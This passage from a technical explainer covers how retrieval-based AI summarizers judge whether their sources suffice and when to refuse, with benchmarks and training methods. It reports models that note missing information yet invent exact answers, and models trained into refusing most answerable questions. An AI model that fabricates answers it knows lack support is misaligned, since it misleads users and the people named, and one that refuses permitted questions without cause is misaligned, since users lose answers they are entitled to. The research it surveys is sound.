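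For trivia, *c* = 1 is often reasonable, because someone who wants to know which journalist eats the most hot dogs loses little if the answer is wrong. Users could also choose *c* themselves.

News is harder because the harm may fall on someone other than the user. If MacIsaac's account is right, he lost a concert because of a false criminal record that did no harm to the person who searched for him. A user who likes bold answers shouldn't be able to lower *c* for accusations against other people. Editors and media lawyers already make such judgements, so a developer could ask them to set a minimum *c*.

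In health, wrong answers can do serious harm, but so can refusals. If the penalty is 9 points for a wrong answer and zero for a refusal (*c* = 9, *r* = 0), the system needs to be 90% sure before it answers. If the user has no doctor nearby and the penalty for a refusal is 4 points, the threshold drops to 50%. Clinicians are better placed than engineers to estimate both penalties, and the estimates should differ between a question about a drug dose and one about sore eyes.

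Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in a test's instructions. Companies could similarly publish a threshold for each subject their products cover. Outsiders could then work out how much worse a company considers a wrong answer than a refusal, and argue about that judgment, which they can't do with a phrase like "high confidence".

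## Can a system tell from the sources alone that they are insufficient?

The score compared with a confidence threshold doesn't have to come from the model that writes the summary. A separate judge can first read the question and the retrieved passages and decide whether the passages contain an answer. In tests, such judges do much better than chance, but their accuracy drops when the insufficient passages closely resemble sufficient ones.

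### An automatic rater

Joren and colleagues prompted a language model to judge whether passages are sufficient to answer a question, and they call this judge an autorater. The model first lists the smaller questions it must answer, including any about assumptions hidden in the main question. It then answers them from the passages and labels the passages 1 (sufficient) or 0 (insufficient). The prompt contains one worked example, which asks in what year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text names the British Railways Board as the publisher and gives its years of operation as 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1.

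*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), by two of the same researchers, gives an example that should get a 0. The question is which famous laboratory contained room 404, the supposed origin of the "Page Not Found" error code. A passage explaining the meaning and causes of a 404 error is very relevant, but it doesn't mention a laboratory.

To test the rater, human experts labelled 115 deliberately difficult cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, agreed with them on 107 (93.0%), and its eight errors were split about equally between the two labels. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between about 87% and 96%. Without the worked example, it agreed with the experts on 87.0% of cases.

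### Judging and writing are different tasks

Joren and colleagues also had five models from 2024 answer the questions in a human-labelled set of this kind. The rest of the answers were correct.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Refused, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Refused, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
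| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly accepted only about four insufficient cases when it judged whether the sources were sufficient, but it gave wrong answers to about 21 of 52 when it had to write the answers. It was evidently much better at noticing a gap when that was its only task, which is a good reason to make the check a separate step.

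The best-known result from this research is that wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Rashtchian and Juan identify the model as Gemma, the smallest of the four that the researchers ran on larger question sets (the others were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The 10.2% is for a whole question set, while the 66.1% is only for the questions on which retrieval fell short, which are probably harder. Gemma's 34.6% in the table also suggests that 66.1% is near the high end of the range. Still, the insufficient passages probably caused some of the increase, because a model is less likely to abstain when it has something to read.

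A later Google study, *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025), found much the same weakness in Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers gave the model batches of Wikipedia pages without the relevant page and told it to reply that the answer was not found if the pages lacked it. It gave a false answer 54.3% of the time. Adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt, half of them showing a correct refusal, made no significant difference.

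In another test, *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from them. The model refused in all 147 runs, even though it could answer many of the questions without them. A writer may therefore refuse correctly when the passages are plainly about something else, but fail to refuse when they are close to the subject but insufficient. A summarizer usually faces the second situation, because its search engine picks the closest passages it can find.

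### Adding confidence to the check

The simplest way to use a sufficiency judge is to refuse whenever it outputs 0. Joren and colleagues thought this too blunt, because on their larger question sets the leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time even when the passages were insufficient. Some of these correct answers came from what the models had learned in training, and others were lucky guesses on questions with only two possible answers.

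The system therefore combined the judge's label with the writer's confidence in its own answer. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) learned from past cases how to weigh the two to predict whether the answer would be wrong, and the system refused whenever the predicted risk was too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate on HotpotQA, a set of questions that often require two facts. Accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points for Gemma at its strictest settings, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. On Musique, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, adding the label was no better than using Gemma's confidence alone.

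The blunt rule does less harm in a summarizer that cites its sources than these figures suggest, because such a summarizer shouldn't give an answer that the passages don't support, even a correct one.

### Harder tests for small models

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested 12 models on 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient cases and instructed them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the insufficient cases and refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones.

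All 12 are small open models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the results don't show how the best commercial models would do. The smallest, SmolLM2-135M, did worst, answering almost everything. But among the six Qwen3 models, a much larger model did only slightly better. The one with 0.6 billion parameters answered 53.7% of the insufficient cases, and the one with 32 billion answered 48.7%.

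Chen, Hua and Xiao then asked whether a cheap program could judge sufficiency before any of these models began to write. They needed fair test cases, and those are surprisingly hard to make. Their approach was to build pairs, each with a sufficient and an insufficient side. In their illustration, the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage says that Bong Joon-ho directed the film, and another gives his year of birth, 1969. They can make an insufficient case in three ways:

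- Deletion removes the passage with the birth year.
- Substitution replaces it with a related passage, such as one about an award the film won in 2019.
- A question swap keeps both passages but asks where he was born.

Each method can leave clues that have nothing to do with sufficiency. Deletion leaves fewer passages, so a program could guess the label by counting them. Substitution often brings in a passage that shares few words with the question. On HotpotQA, a program that used only the lowest word overlap between any passage and the question ranked the sufficient and insufficient sets correctly 94.1% of the time. When the researchers added the same 20 passages to both sets, its score fell to 51.0%, about the same as guessing. But a program given the passages without the question still scored 74.3%, so other clues remained.

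Test results also depend on how the unanswerable questions are chosen. In SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, counting the words a question shares with the passage separates answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but only 57.3% of the time when people have written the unanswerable questions about the same passage. A developer who tests a sufficiency check on randomly mismatched questions could therefore get a near-perfect score from a system that only counts shared words.

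### RINSE and its three signals

The researchers' own program, RINSE, adds up three signals, each for a different way in which evidence can fall short:

1. The content signal splits the question into short overlapping pieces and checks whether some passage matches each one. It should detect a missing part.
2. The span signal uses a small model trained to pick out answers or report that there is none. It should detect passages that stay on the subject without offering an answer.
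3. The cross-passage signal has a 1.5-billion-parameter language model read the question and the top five passages together. RINSE doesn't ask this model for an opinion. It measures how far the model's internal state lies in a direction that, in training cases, separated sufficient sets from insufficient ones.

Larger sets of passages tend to get higher raw scores, so RINSE corrects for size before adding the signals with equal weight:

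score = Σ (*h* − *c*(*n*) − *μ*)/*σ*

For each signal, *h* is the raw score, *c*(*n*) is the correction for a set of *n* passages, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and spread of the corrected scores in training.

Across six datasets, RINSE scored the sufficient sources higher than the insufficient ones in 83.7% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The best earlier method did so in 74.6% of pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, using Joren and colleagues' instructions, did so in 78.4%. RINSE takes about 37 milliseconds per question on one graphics processor, so running it on every query takes little compute.

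The comparison with GPT-6 Luna somewhat favors RINSE. GPT-6 Luna could only reply yes or no, so it often gave both items in a pair the same label, and each tie counted as half a point. It also received only the first 1,600 characters of each passage, which may have cut off facts it needed. On SQuAD 2.0, which has carefully written unanswerable questions, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.799 and RINSE scored 0.684.

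When a judge answers only yes or no, a score of 0.784 means that about 78% of its labels were right, because a correctly ordered pair has two right labels and a tie has one. The older Gemini model got 93% right with the same instructions on Joren and colleagues' 115 cases. Harder cases are the most likely reason for the difference, and a developer shouldn't expect 93% in practice.

RINSE's 0.837 measures only how well it orders the two cases in a pair. A live system has one set of passages and nothing to compare it with, so it needs a fixed cut-off. When Chen, Hua and Xiao used RINSE with a cut-off to decide whether to call the 12 models, the models answered fewer of the insufficient cases (51.1%, down from 63.6%) but also fewer of the sufficient ones (78.3%, down from 86.1%).

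Whether this check is worth using depends on how often sources are insufficient. Suppose every answer from sufficient sources is right, every answer from insufficient sources is wrong, and refusing does neither good nor harm. If sources are insufficient for half of requests, the check is worth using once a wrong answer does about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If they are insufficient for only one request in ten, the harm has to be almost six times the good.

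### The three gaps in the treasurer case

The four pages about the treasurer have all three kinds of gap. No page covers the council's reason, so part of the question is unanswered. The vacancy notice is on the subject but doesn't answer the question. The reprints allege theft and the notice reports a vacant post, but nothing connects the two, so the pages don't provide an answer even when read together.

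RINSE's first two signals might well miss this. The notice matches the part of the question about this town's council, and the other town's story matches the part about dismissing a treasurer, so the content signal could count every part as covered. The span signal checks for text that resembles an answer, which both the accusation and the other town's story may provide. The same problem limited its score to 0.508 on NeoQA, a set of invented news stories, where the remaining articles still contained plausible answers. The cross-passage signal would then have to detect that the pages concern two different towns.

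### Checking a draft answer

Judging whether sources are sufficient is easier if the judge knows which answer the system intends to give. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) has a model draft an answer, then checks whether the passages support it, refute it or are insufficient to decide. The user sees the draft only if the verdict is "supported" and a separate score is high enough. That score falls when the evidence is uncertain or conflicting.

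In the treasurer case, the system might draft the claim that the council dismissed her for theft. Based on the four pages alone, the verdict on that claim should be "insufficient". If minutes showing that she had retired became available, the verdict should change to "refuted", and the system could report the retirement instead of refusing.

SURE-RAG compares the draft with each passage separately and estimates the chance that the passage supports it, refutes it or does neither. A second, simpler model then evaluates the estimates for all passages together, because one supportive passage can obscure a missing fact elsewhere, and averaging over all passages can obscure a single decisive contradiction.

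Qiu, Han and Huang tested SURE-RAG on 4,026 cases built from 900 HotpotQA questions. They measured performance by macro-F1, which gives the three verdicts equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The best version scored 0.9075, compared with 0.6516 for averaging over the passages. A model that read the question, draft and passages together scored 0.8888, so most of the gain over averaging is possible without SURE-RAG's more elaborate design. Unlike that model, SURE-RAG also records why it reached its verdict.

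When the system answered only the 30% of cases it was surest about, 16.4% of those answers lacked proper support, compared with 25.9% for the averaging method. The advantage disappeared when 70% of cases were answered. The reported figures suggest that only about a third of the cases had supporting evidence, so a system that answers 70% of them is bound to give many answers it shouldn't, even if its ranking is sound.

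There are two reasons to doubt that the high score would carry over to a real product. SURE-RAG used retrieval scores that came from the way the researchers built the test, and without them its macro-F1 fell to about 0.84. It also did badly on HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers, some of which don't match their sources. It scored 0.33 out of 1 at finding those mismatched answers, while GPT-4o scored 0.74. GPT-4o had done worse than SURE-RAG on the HotpotQA cases. Qiu, Han and Huang conclude that the two tests pose different problems, but a summarizer has to deal with both.

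### Saying what is missing

In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge whether the sources are sufficient and to identify what is missing, because a system can't work out what to do next from a verdict of "insufficient" alone. Suppose the question is which country the director of *Home Alone* was born in, and the first search finds that Chris Columbus directed it but not where he was born. The model then records that Columbus's country of birth is missing, and the system uses that record in its next search.

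On HotpotQA, this judge wrongly called the evidence sufficient in 6.44% of cases and wrongly called it insufficient in 31.60%. It is therefore cautious, though some of the 31.60% may not be real errors. Li and colleagues counted the evidence as sufficient if the search had found all the right documents, but the judge saw only sentences selected from them. If the selection dropped the crucial sentence, the judge was right to call the evidence insufficient.

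The system searches up to four times and then answers, even if the judge still rates the evidence insufficient. That makes sense in a benchmark, where every question has an answer. In a summarizer, it would be natural to refuse after the fourth failed search, and the refusal could include the recorded gap as the reason.

Google has put a similar check into a preview product for businesses. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a doctor who asks about a patient's discharge medicines, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds only the medicines and diet. The checker compares the passages and a draft answer with the request, detects that allergies are missing, and makes the system search again for words such as "rashes". With this design, the system correctly answered 90.1% of 824 test questions when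 it had to choose among four document collections.

That figure doesn't measure how well the system recognizes when to stop searching. The announcement presents persistence as the main advantage, and further searching helps if the allergy note exists. If nobody wrote one, the doctor needs to know that the records don't mention allergies, which doesn't mean the patient has none.

### Requests without a single answer

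Nearly all of these tests use questions with short, definite answers. Joren and colleagues note that they didn't test summarization requests, such as one to summarize reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca. Under their definition, sources are sufficient if they allow a plausible answer, and for an open request they almost always do. If a user asks what is known about the treasurer's departure, "the post is vacant" is a plausible answer, so even the council's notice alone could count as sufficient.

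The usual solution is to split the request into sub-questions and judge each one. For the treasurer, the result might look like this:

| Sub-question | Notice | Two reprints | Other town's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post vacant? | Yes | No answer | No answer |
| Was she dismissed, or did she resign? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| What reason did the council give? | No answer | No answer | No answer |
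| Has anyone accused her of wrongdoing? | No answer | Yes, anonymously | No answer |
| Has she responded? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The pages answer two of the five sub-questions, a share that Ju, Verberne and colleagues (2025) call the coverage of the passages in *Controlled Retrieval-augmented Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG*. (Coverage can also mean the share of requests that a system answers.) A language model rates how well each passage answers each sub-question on a scale from 0 to 5, and a sub-question normally counts as covered if any passage scores at least 3. Because the method rates each passage separately, it can miss an answer that requires combining two.

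A system shouldn't decide whether to refuse based on a percentage alone. The pages could cover four of the five sub-questions and still lack the reason for the departure, which is probably what the user wants most. The table is more useful as a plan for a partial summary, since it shows what the system can report and what it should say is missing. *MARA* (2026), a system for answering questions about documents, has a middle grade of "partially sufficient" for such cases.

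Low coverage may also result from poor search. Ju and colleagues took their sub-questions from human-written summaries of news articles and kept only the sub-questions that the articles could answer. All the articles were in the collection, but various search methods retrieved passages that covered only about 39% to 56% of the sub-questions. A system that refused at that point would often have done so because the search missed available sources.

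A refusal check also needs a way to choose the sub-questions. In *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026) had a language model write ten for each request, then selected documents that together answered as many as possible. This method scored 0.702 on a measure that rewards new information and penalizes repetition. The score fell to 0.672 when the model wrote the sub-questions from the retrieved documents instead of the request, because the questions could cover only things that some document already discussed. This would be a serious flaw in a refusal check. A list drawn from the four treasurer pages might leave out the council's reason, and the pages' coverage would then look excellent despite the gap.

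The model's judgements about which documents answer which sub-questions were a bigger weakness than the wording of the sub-questions. Replacing the sub-questions with the reference list of facts that a full answer should contain raised the score by only 0.016. Also replacing the model's judgements with the reference judgements raised it by a further 0.169. So a system that has split an open request into simple questions still has the original difficulty of telling a passage that answers a question from one that is merely about it.

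Good coverage doesn't guarantee a complete summary either. Even when Tu and colleagues used the reference judgements to select documents, the model's answers conveyed no more of the facts than before. A system therefore also needs to check the finished text against the list of sub-questions.

### When the sources are sufficient but false

A sufficiency judge has to ignore what it learned in training, or it might accept thin evidence because it can already answer the question. Li and colleagues build this rule into their judge. But the rule also leaves the judge with no basis for rejecting a passage that is wrong. Rashtchian and Juan's example of a sufficient passage says that the 404 error is named after a room at CERN, a story widely regarded as a myth.

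A writer that follows its sources strictly has the same problem. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* refused every time the passages were off topic, but it relied on false information when the researchers tampered with relevant ones. Its instructions allowed it to use nothing else. It was even about six percentage points more accurate with no passages than with genuine ones, since it couldn't fall back on its own knowledge when the search missed. (The questions were about famous people and things, so this wouldn't hold for a small-town treasurer.)

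Contradictory passages count as insufficient, which offers some protection. If one page says the treasurer stole money and another says an audit found nothing missing, the judge should rate the sources insufficient. But this works only if the search finds the second page. In a data void there may be no such page, and the judge could pass an accusation that nobody has checked.

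## Can the model's own uncertainty, or its training, make it stop?

Instead of relying on a separate sufficiency judge, a developer can measure how much the model's answers vary, check its draft against the sources, or train it to refuse. Each method can catch a model that is guessing, but none helps much when a source is wrong.

### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer when it gets the same question again. Farquhar and colleagues built a test on this in the journal Nature in 2024. Their measure, semantic entropy, compares the meanings of the answers rather than their wording. *HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of ways to detect made-up answers, sets out the calculation:

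1. The system puts the same question to the model *K* times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
2. A second model compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other.
3. The system works out the share *p* of answers in each group.
4. It calculates the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, over all the groups.

The developer sets a threshold, and the system refuses if the entropy is above it.

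Suppose the search in the treasurer case returns only the council's notice, and the system asks ten times why she left. Four answers say that she retired, three that she stole money, two that she found another job and one that she was ill. The entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28

Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* divides by this maximum, which gives 0.56 here. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would correctly refuse.

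Low entropy doesn't always mean that the system has an answer. The entropy is also zero if all ten samples are refusals stating that the notice contains no reason.

If the method samples ten answers, it takes about ten times the computing of a single answer, plus up to 45 comparisons between pairs. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical estimate that takes less computing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by predicting the entropy from the model's internal state, and *SEReDeEP* (2025) adapts the idea to systems that retrieve passages. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) needs only the word probabilities from a single answer. Across eight sets of questions and ten models, its score detected hallucinations about as well as methods that sample many answers, so the computing required is no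 longer a good reason to skip this kind of check.

### When every sample repeats the same page

If the two reprints of the anonymous accusation are added, all ten samples may say that the council dismissed her for theft. The entropy then falls to zero, and the system shows the accusation with the highest possible confidence.

This weakness is inherent in the method because, as *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) points out, semantic entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities. A retrieved page changes those probabilities, but the calculation doesn't check whether the page is true. Every sample based on Germain's hot dog page would have named Germain. The single-answer score probably has the same problem, because a model copying a sentence from a page assigns high probability to each next word.

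One possible fix is to give each sample a different selection of pages, so that the samples disagree when an answer depends on one page. Copied pages weaken this fix too. If each sample gets two of the four treasurer pages at random, five of the six possible pairs include at least one reprint, so most samples would still mention theft unless the system had first recognized the reprints as one source.

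*Reliability Scales Inversely* also adapts semantic entropy to single claims, which suits summaries better. The method draws 25 more answers and records whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If the answers are spread across these labels, the claim is suspect. A developer who uses this score should also check which label is most common. If none of the 25 answers mentions the claim, they all get the same label and the entropy is zero, even though none supports it.

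### Checking a draft claim by claim

Comparing the draft with the sources avoids some of these problems, because a claim that the model repeats every time still fails if no page contains it. The system splits its draft into single claims, looks for a passage that supports each one, deletes the claims that fail and rewrites the rest as a text. Here is how that might go for a draft with 12 claims about the treasurer:

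| Claim in the draft | Support in the four pages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The council lists the treasurer's post as vacant | Notice | Keep |
| The notice gives no reason | Notice | Keep |
| Two websites accuse her of theft | Reprints | Keep |
| The accusation is anonymous | Reprints | Keep |
| Both websites carry the same text | Reprints | Keep |
| The council dismissed her | None | Delete |
| It did so because of the theft | None | Delete |
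| An audit found money missing | Other town's story | Delete |
| The vote was unanimous | Other town's story | Delete |
| Police are investigating | None | Delete |
| She denies the accusation | None | Delete |
| Her deputy has taken over | None | Delete |

Five claims survive, and whether that is too few depends on the rule. A system that requires half of the draft to survive would refuse, while one that requires three claims would show the text. Neither rule is very good, because a model can pass both by padding its draft with trivial claims. A better test is whether the surviving claims answer the user's question. Here they don't give the reason for her departure, so the system should offer a partial summary at most.

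The checker will also make mistakes. If it judges each claim correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it catches all seven unsupported claims in about 48% of such drafts. Human reviewers agreed 98% of the time with the model that Xu and colleagues used on AI Overviews, and at that rate the checker would catch all seven in about 87% of drafts. It is most likely to miss the claims about the audit and the unanimous vote, because a page does contain those facts, but about another town.

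### Deleting claims with a guarantee

The table treats support as yes or no, but a system can also score each claim and delete those below a threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto choose the threshold so that a set share of outputs contains no false claims, using the calibration described earlier. In their best scoring method, GPT-4 wrote five more versions of each text, and a claim's score was the number of versions that contained it. They broke ties using GPT-4's stated confidence.

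They tested the method on 50 prompts from each of three collections and checked the claims themselves using Google. The filter had to remove roughly half of the claims to raise the share of fully correct biographies to about 80%. On ordinary search questions, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by around 15 percentage points. In mathematics, deleting about a tenth had a similar effect.

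In a separate test, the researchers split the data in half at random 1,000 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and checking it on the other. The share of correct outputs was close to the target on average, but its standard deviation was about 9 percentage points, so a system with an 80% target could easily end up at 71% or 89%. A larger calibration set would reduce this variation.

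Filtering can also remove important information even when every remaining claim is true. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name, and the filter kept only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. The result is accurate, but a reader who wanted one of the others can no longer tell from it that the name is ambiguous.

Mohri and Hashimoto define a correct claim as one that follows from some reference, which the developer can choose. They checked facts against the web. A summarizer's developer could use the retrieved pages instead, and the guarantee would then cover whether the sources support the claims. But the score still comes from how well the model's own versions agree, so a planted page could put a false claim in all five. Calibration corrects for this only if the test cases include enough planted pages.

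Later work has mostly dealt with claims that depend on one another. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* builds a graph linking each claim to those that follow from it, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which applies such filtering to scientific text, objects that the method assumes someone knows the true dependencies, which may not be the case in practice.

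### Drafting several summaries

A summary can mislead even if the sources support every claim in it. If eight trials find that a drug does nothing and two find that it helps, a summary that mentions only those two contains no unsupported claim.

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, proposed checking whether a summary's overall message matches its sources. They worked with medical reviews from Cochrane, an organization that assesses the evidence on treatments. The system wrote five deliberately varied drafts, and a program called RobotReviewer labelled each trial and each draft as reporting a significant effect or not. The system then showed the most probable draft whose label matched that of most trials. If no draft matched, it abstained.

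GPT-4 abstained on 45% of the reviews, and 12 other models abstained on between 9% and 43%. Excluding the reviews it abstained on, the share of GPT-4's summaries that matched the review's statistical result stayed at 64.0%. Some of the other models improved by a few points.

RobotReviewer is probably much of the reason. Its labels for human-written Cochrane summaries matched the statistical result only 68.6% of the time. A system that relies on such unreliable labels will reject many good drafts and accept some bad ones. The variety of the drafts also mattered. One model's abstention rate rose from 35.5% to 50.5% with a standard method that produces similar drafts, so some refusals happened only because the system hadn't tried a different enough draft.

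A majority vote also gives a trial of 20 patients the same weight as a trial of 2,000, and the check covers only the direction of the result, not the strength of the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the Cochrane authors wrote that ibuprofen appears to help children with migraine, but the evidence was low-quality and came from two small trials. A draft that left out this warning would have received the same label.

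### Training a model to refuse

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on examples of good responses, including some where the passages are insufficient and the response says so. This makes the model more likely to produce the words in those responses.

Preference training takes pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. According to *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Trust-Align builds a large collection of such pairs to teach a model to stick to its sources. This kind of training can make a model abstain too often. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added the option "Cannot be determined" to a science test in which every question has an answer. One small model chose it for 86.5% of the questions after preference training, compared with 7.1% for a baseline model.

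In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. By the refusal rule, a model with this reward should answer when it is more than 50% sure.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) makes the reward for "I don't know" adjustable by stating it in each prompt, from 0.2 to 0.8 points. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is higher than that reward. A company could then ask for more caution on medical questions than on trivia without training a second model.

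### Does reasoning training help?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that writing out a chain of reasoning before answering, as many recent models do, makes models worse at noticing missing information. Their benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a model shouldn't answer definitively. For example, one question asks how much of a medicine to give a dog, and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

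To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average when they should have, and they were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, their strongest subjects. Letting one of them reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but it abstained no better, or did worse. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

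Later studies support this finding, which would otherwise rest on only two pairs of models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions and attributed the reasoning models' weakness at abstaining to their reasoning training. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 pictures with instructions for a robot, including some that the robot couldn't carry out as stated. The model abstained less often at higher levels of reasoning effort.

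Models often notice that information is missing but answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but don't say so. *AbstentionOPSD* gives the example of a question about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, with the price of the first minutes left out. Reasoning models regularly write in their reasoning that the price is missing, then assume one and give an exact amount. Even when Qwen3-4B explicitly identified missing information, it made up an answer more than 40% of the time.

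Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reasoning models fail to stop because of how they are rewarded. Reasoning training mostly uses problems with a definite answer that a program can check, so the model never earns a reward for stopping. If they are right, a fairly small correction might be enough, and *AbstentionOPSD* suggests that it is. The paper gave one copy of Qwen3-4B a two-sentence instruction to abstain if a question was unanswerable, and trained another copy to behave the same way without the instruction. The training used only the payphone question and lasted ten steps. The share of unanswerable questions that the model handled correctly rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, while its score on answerable ones fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. When the training was repeated with the missing price put back into the question, the improvement disappeared.

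The instruction alone, without training, raised the first figure to 74.8% and barely changed the results on answerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written instruction helps. Developers should therefore try an instruction first, although the summarizers Belem and colleagues tested often wrote a summary anyway when they were allowed to refuse.

### Scores of recent models

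AbstentionBench has few results for newer commercial models. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, has figures from May 2026 for two of the benchmark's datasets, in *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* (2026) and *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* (2026). The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. The last row shows a small model trained with *TIAR* (2026), another reinforcement learning method for teaching abstention.

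| Model | Maths problems with missing information | Questions whose answers have changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.3% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 62.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TIAR | 56.6% | 71.4% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 55 unanswerable questions per dataset, so the small differences in the first column mean little. The second column is hard to interpret because the benchmark treats a question as unanswerable if its answer changed after the models' training data ended. A newer model may have learned the new answer and be right to give it. Companies have since replaced all three commercial models.

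*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research. Each question included an option to abstain and came in two versions, one with a correct answer among the choices and one with a wrong answer in its place. A model that can tell the difference should abstain far more often in the second version.

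The models abstained on 0.0% to 63.0% of the questions that had a correct option. Removing that option raised the rate by only about 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra's rate rose the most, from 63.0% to about 74%. It also had the best overall score, 54.1%, compared with the 50% that a program would have scored by always abstaining.

This is a hard test because the models had no access to the research papers. A model that hasn't encountered a finding can't determine whether the right answer is on the list, so "I abstain" is an honest reply in both versions. But some models also abstained more often than others, whether or not the right answer was listed.

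### What the model knows and what the sources show

The Arctic questions illustrate an objection to much of this training. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones teaches a model to estimate whether it knows something, but a summarizer needs to judge whether its sources show it. If the model remembers a treasurer's name from training, it may be confident and even correct, and the reward will encourage it to answer although none of the four pages gives a name. Conversely, a model that has learned to give low confidence to its answers on obscure subjects may refuse to report an unfamiliar fact that the pages clearly state.

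But a developer can reward the model for judging and quoting its sources. GRACE does this for systems that retrieve passages. Zhao and colleagues start with questions for which people have already marked the passages and sentences that support the answer. They collect passages with five retrieval methods, ranging from perfect to random. They make sure the supporting passages are present in half of the resulting cases and replace them with distracting passages in the other half. Because many of the distractors come from real searches, the model can't succeed just by spotting off-topic passages.

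The model must then choose between two kinds of response. If it judges the passages sufficient, it quotes the supporting sentences and answers. If not, it says so, and may add an answer from its parametric knowledge. The program awards points in stages and stops at the first failure:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong judgement about the passages | 0.5 |
| Correctly judges the passages insufficient | 1.5 |
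| Correctly judges the passages sufficient | 1.5, plus points for the quotation and answer |

The extra points depend on how closely the quoted sentences and the answer match the marked ones. An answer from memory earns nothing, even if it is correct.

For each question, the model writes eight responses, and training compares each response's score with the group's average. Suppose the passages in the treasurer case are insufficient. In five responses, the model claims to have found evidence, and each gets 0.5 points. In the other three, it reports that the passages are insufficient, and each gets 1.5. The average is 0.875, so training makes reports of insufficient passages more likely and claims of evidence less likely.

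The point values also determine how cautious the model should become. If it thinks the passages are sufficient with probability *p*, and expects *x* extra points for its quotation and answer, it scores more on average by answering when

*p* > 1/(2 + *x*)

With *x* = 1, the model should answer when it is only a third sure that the sources are sufficient. That may be acceptable for trivia, but for accusations of crime a developer would have to penalize false claims of evidence much more heavily.

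Zhao and colleagues tested GRACE on HotpotQA and on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. All rows below use the same small model, Qwen3-4B. ARENA is a reinforcement learning method whose reward doesn't account for missing evidence.

| Training | QASPER: right when sufficient | QASPER: gap recognized | HotpotQA: right when sufficient | HotpotQA: gap recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
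| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| Trust-Align | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

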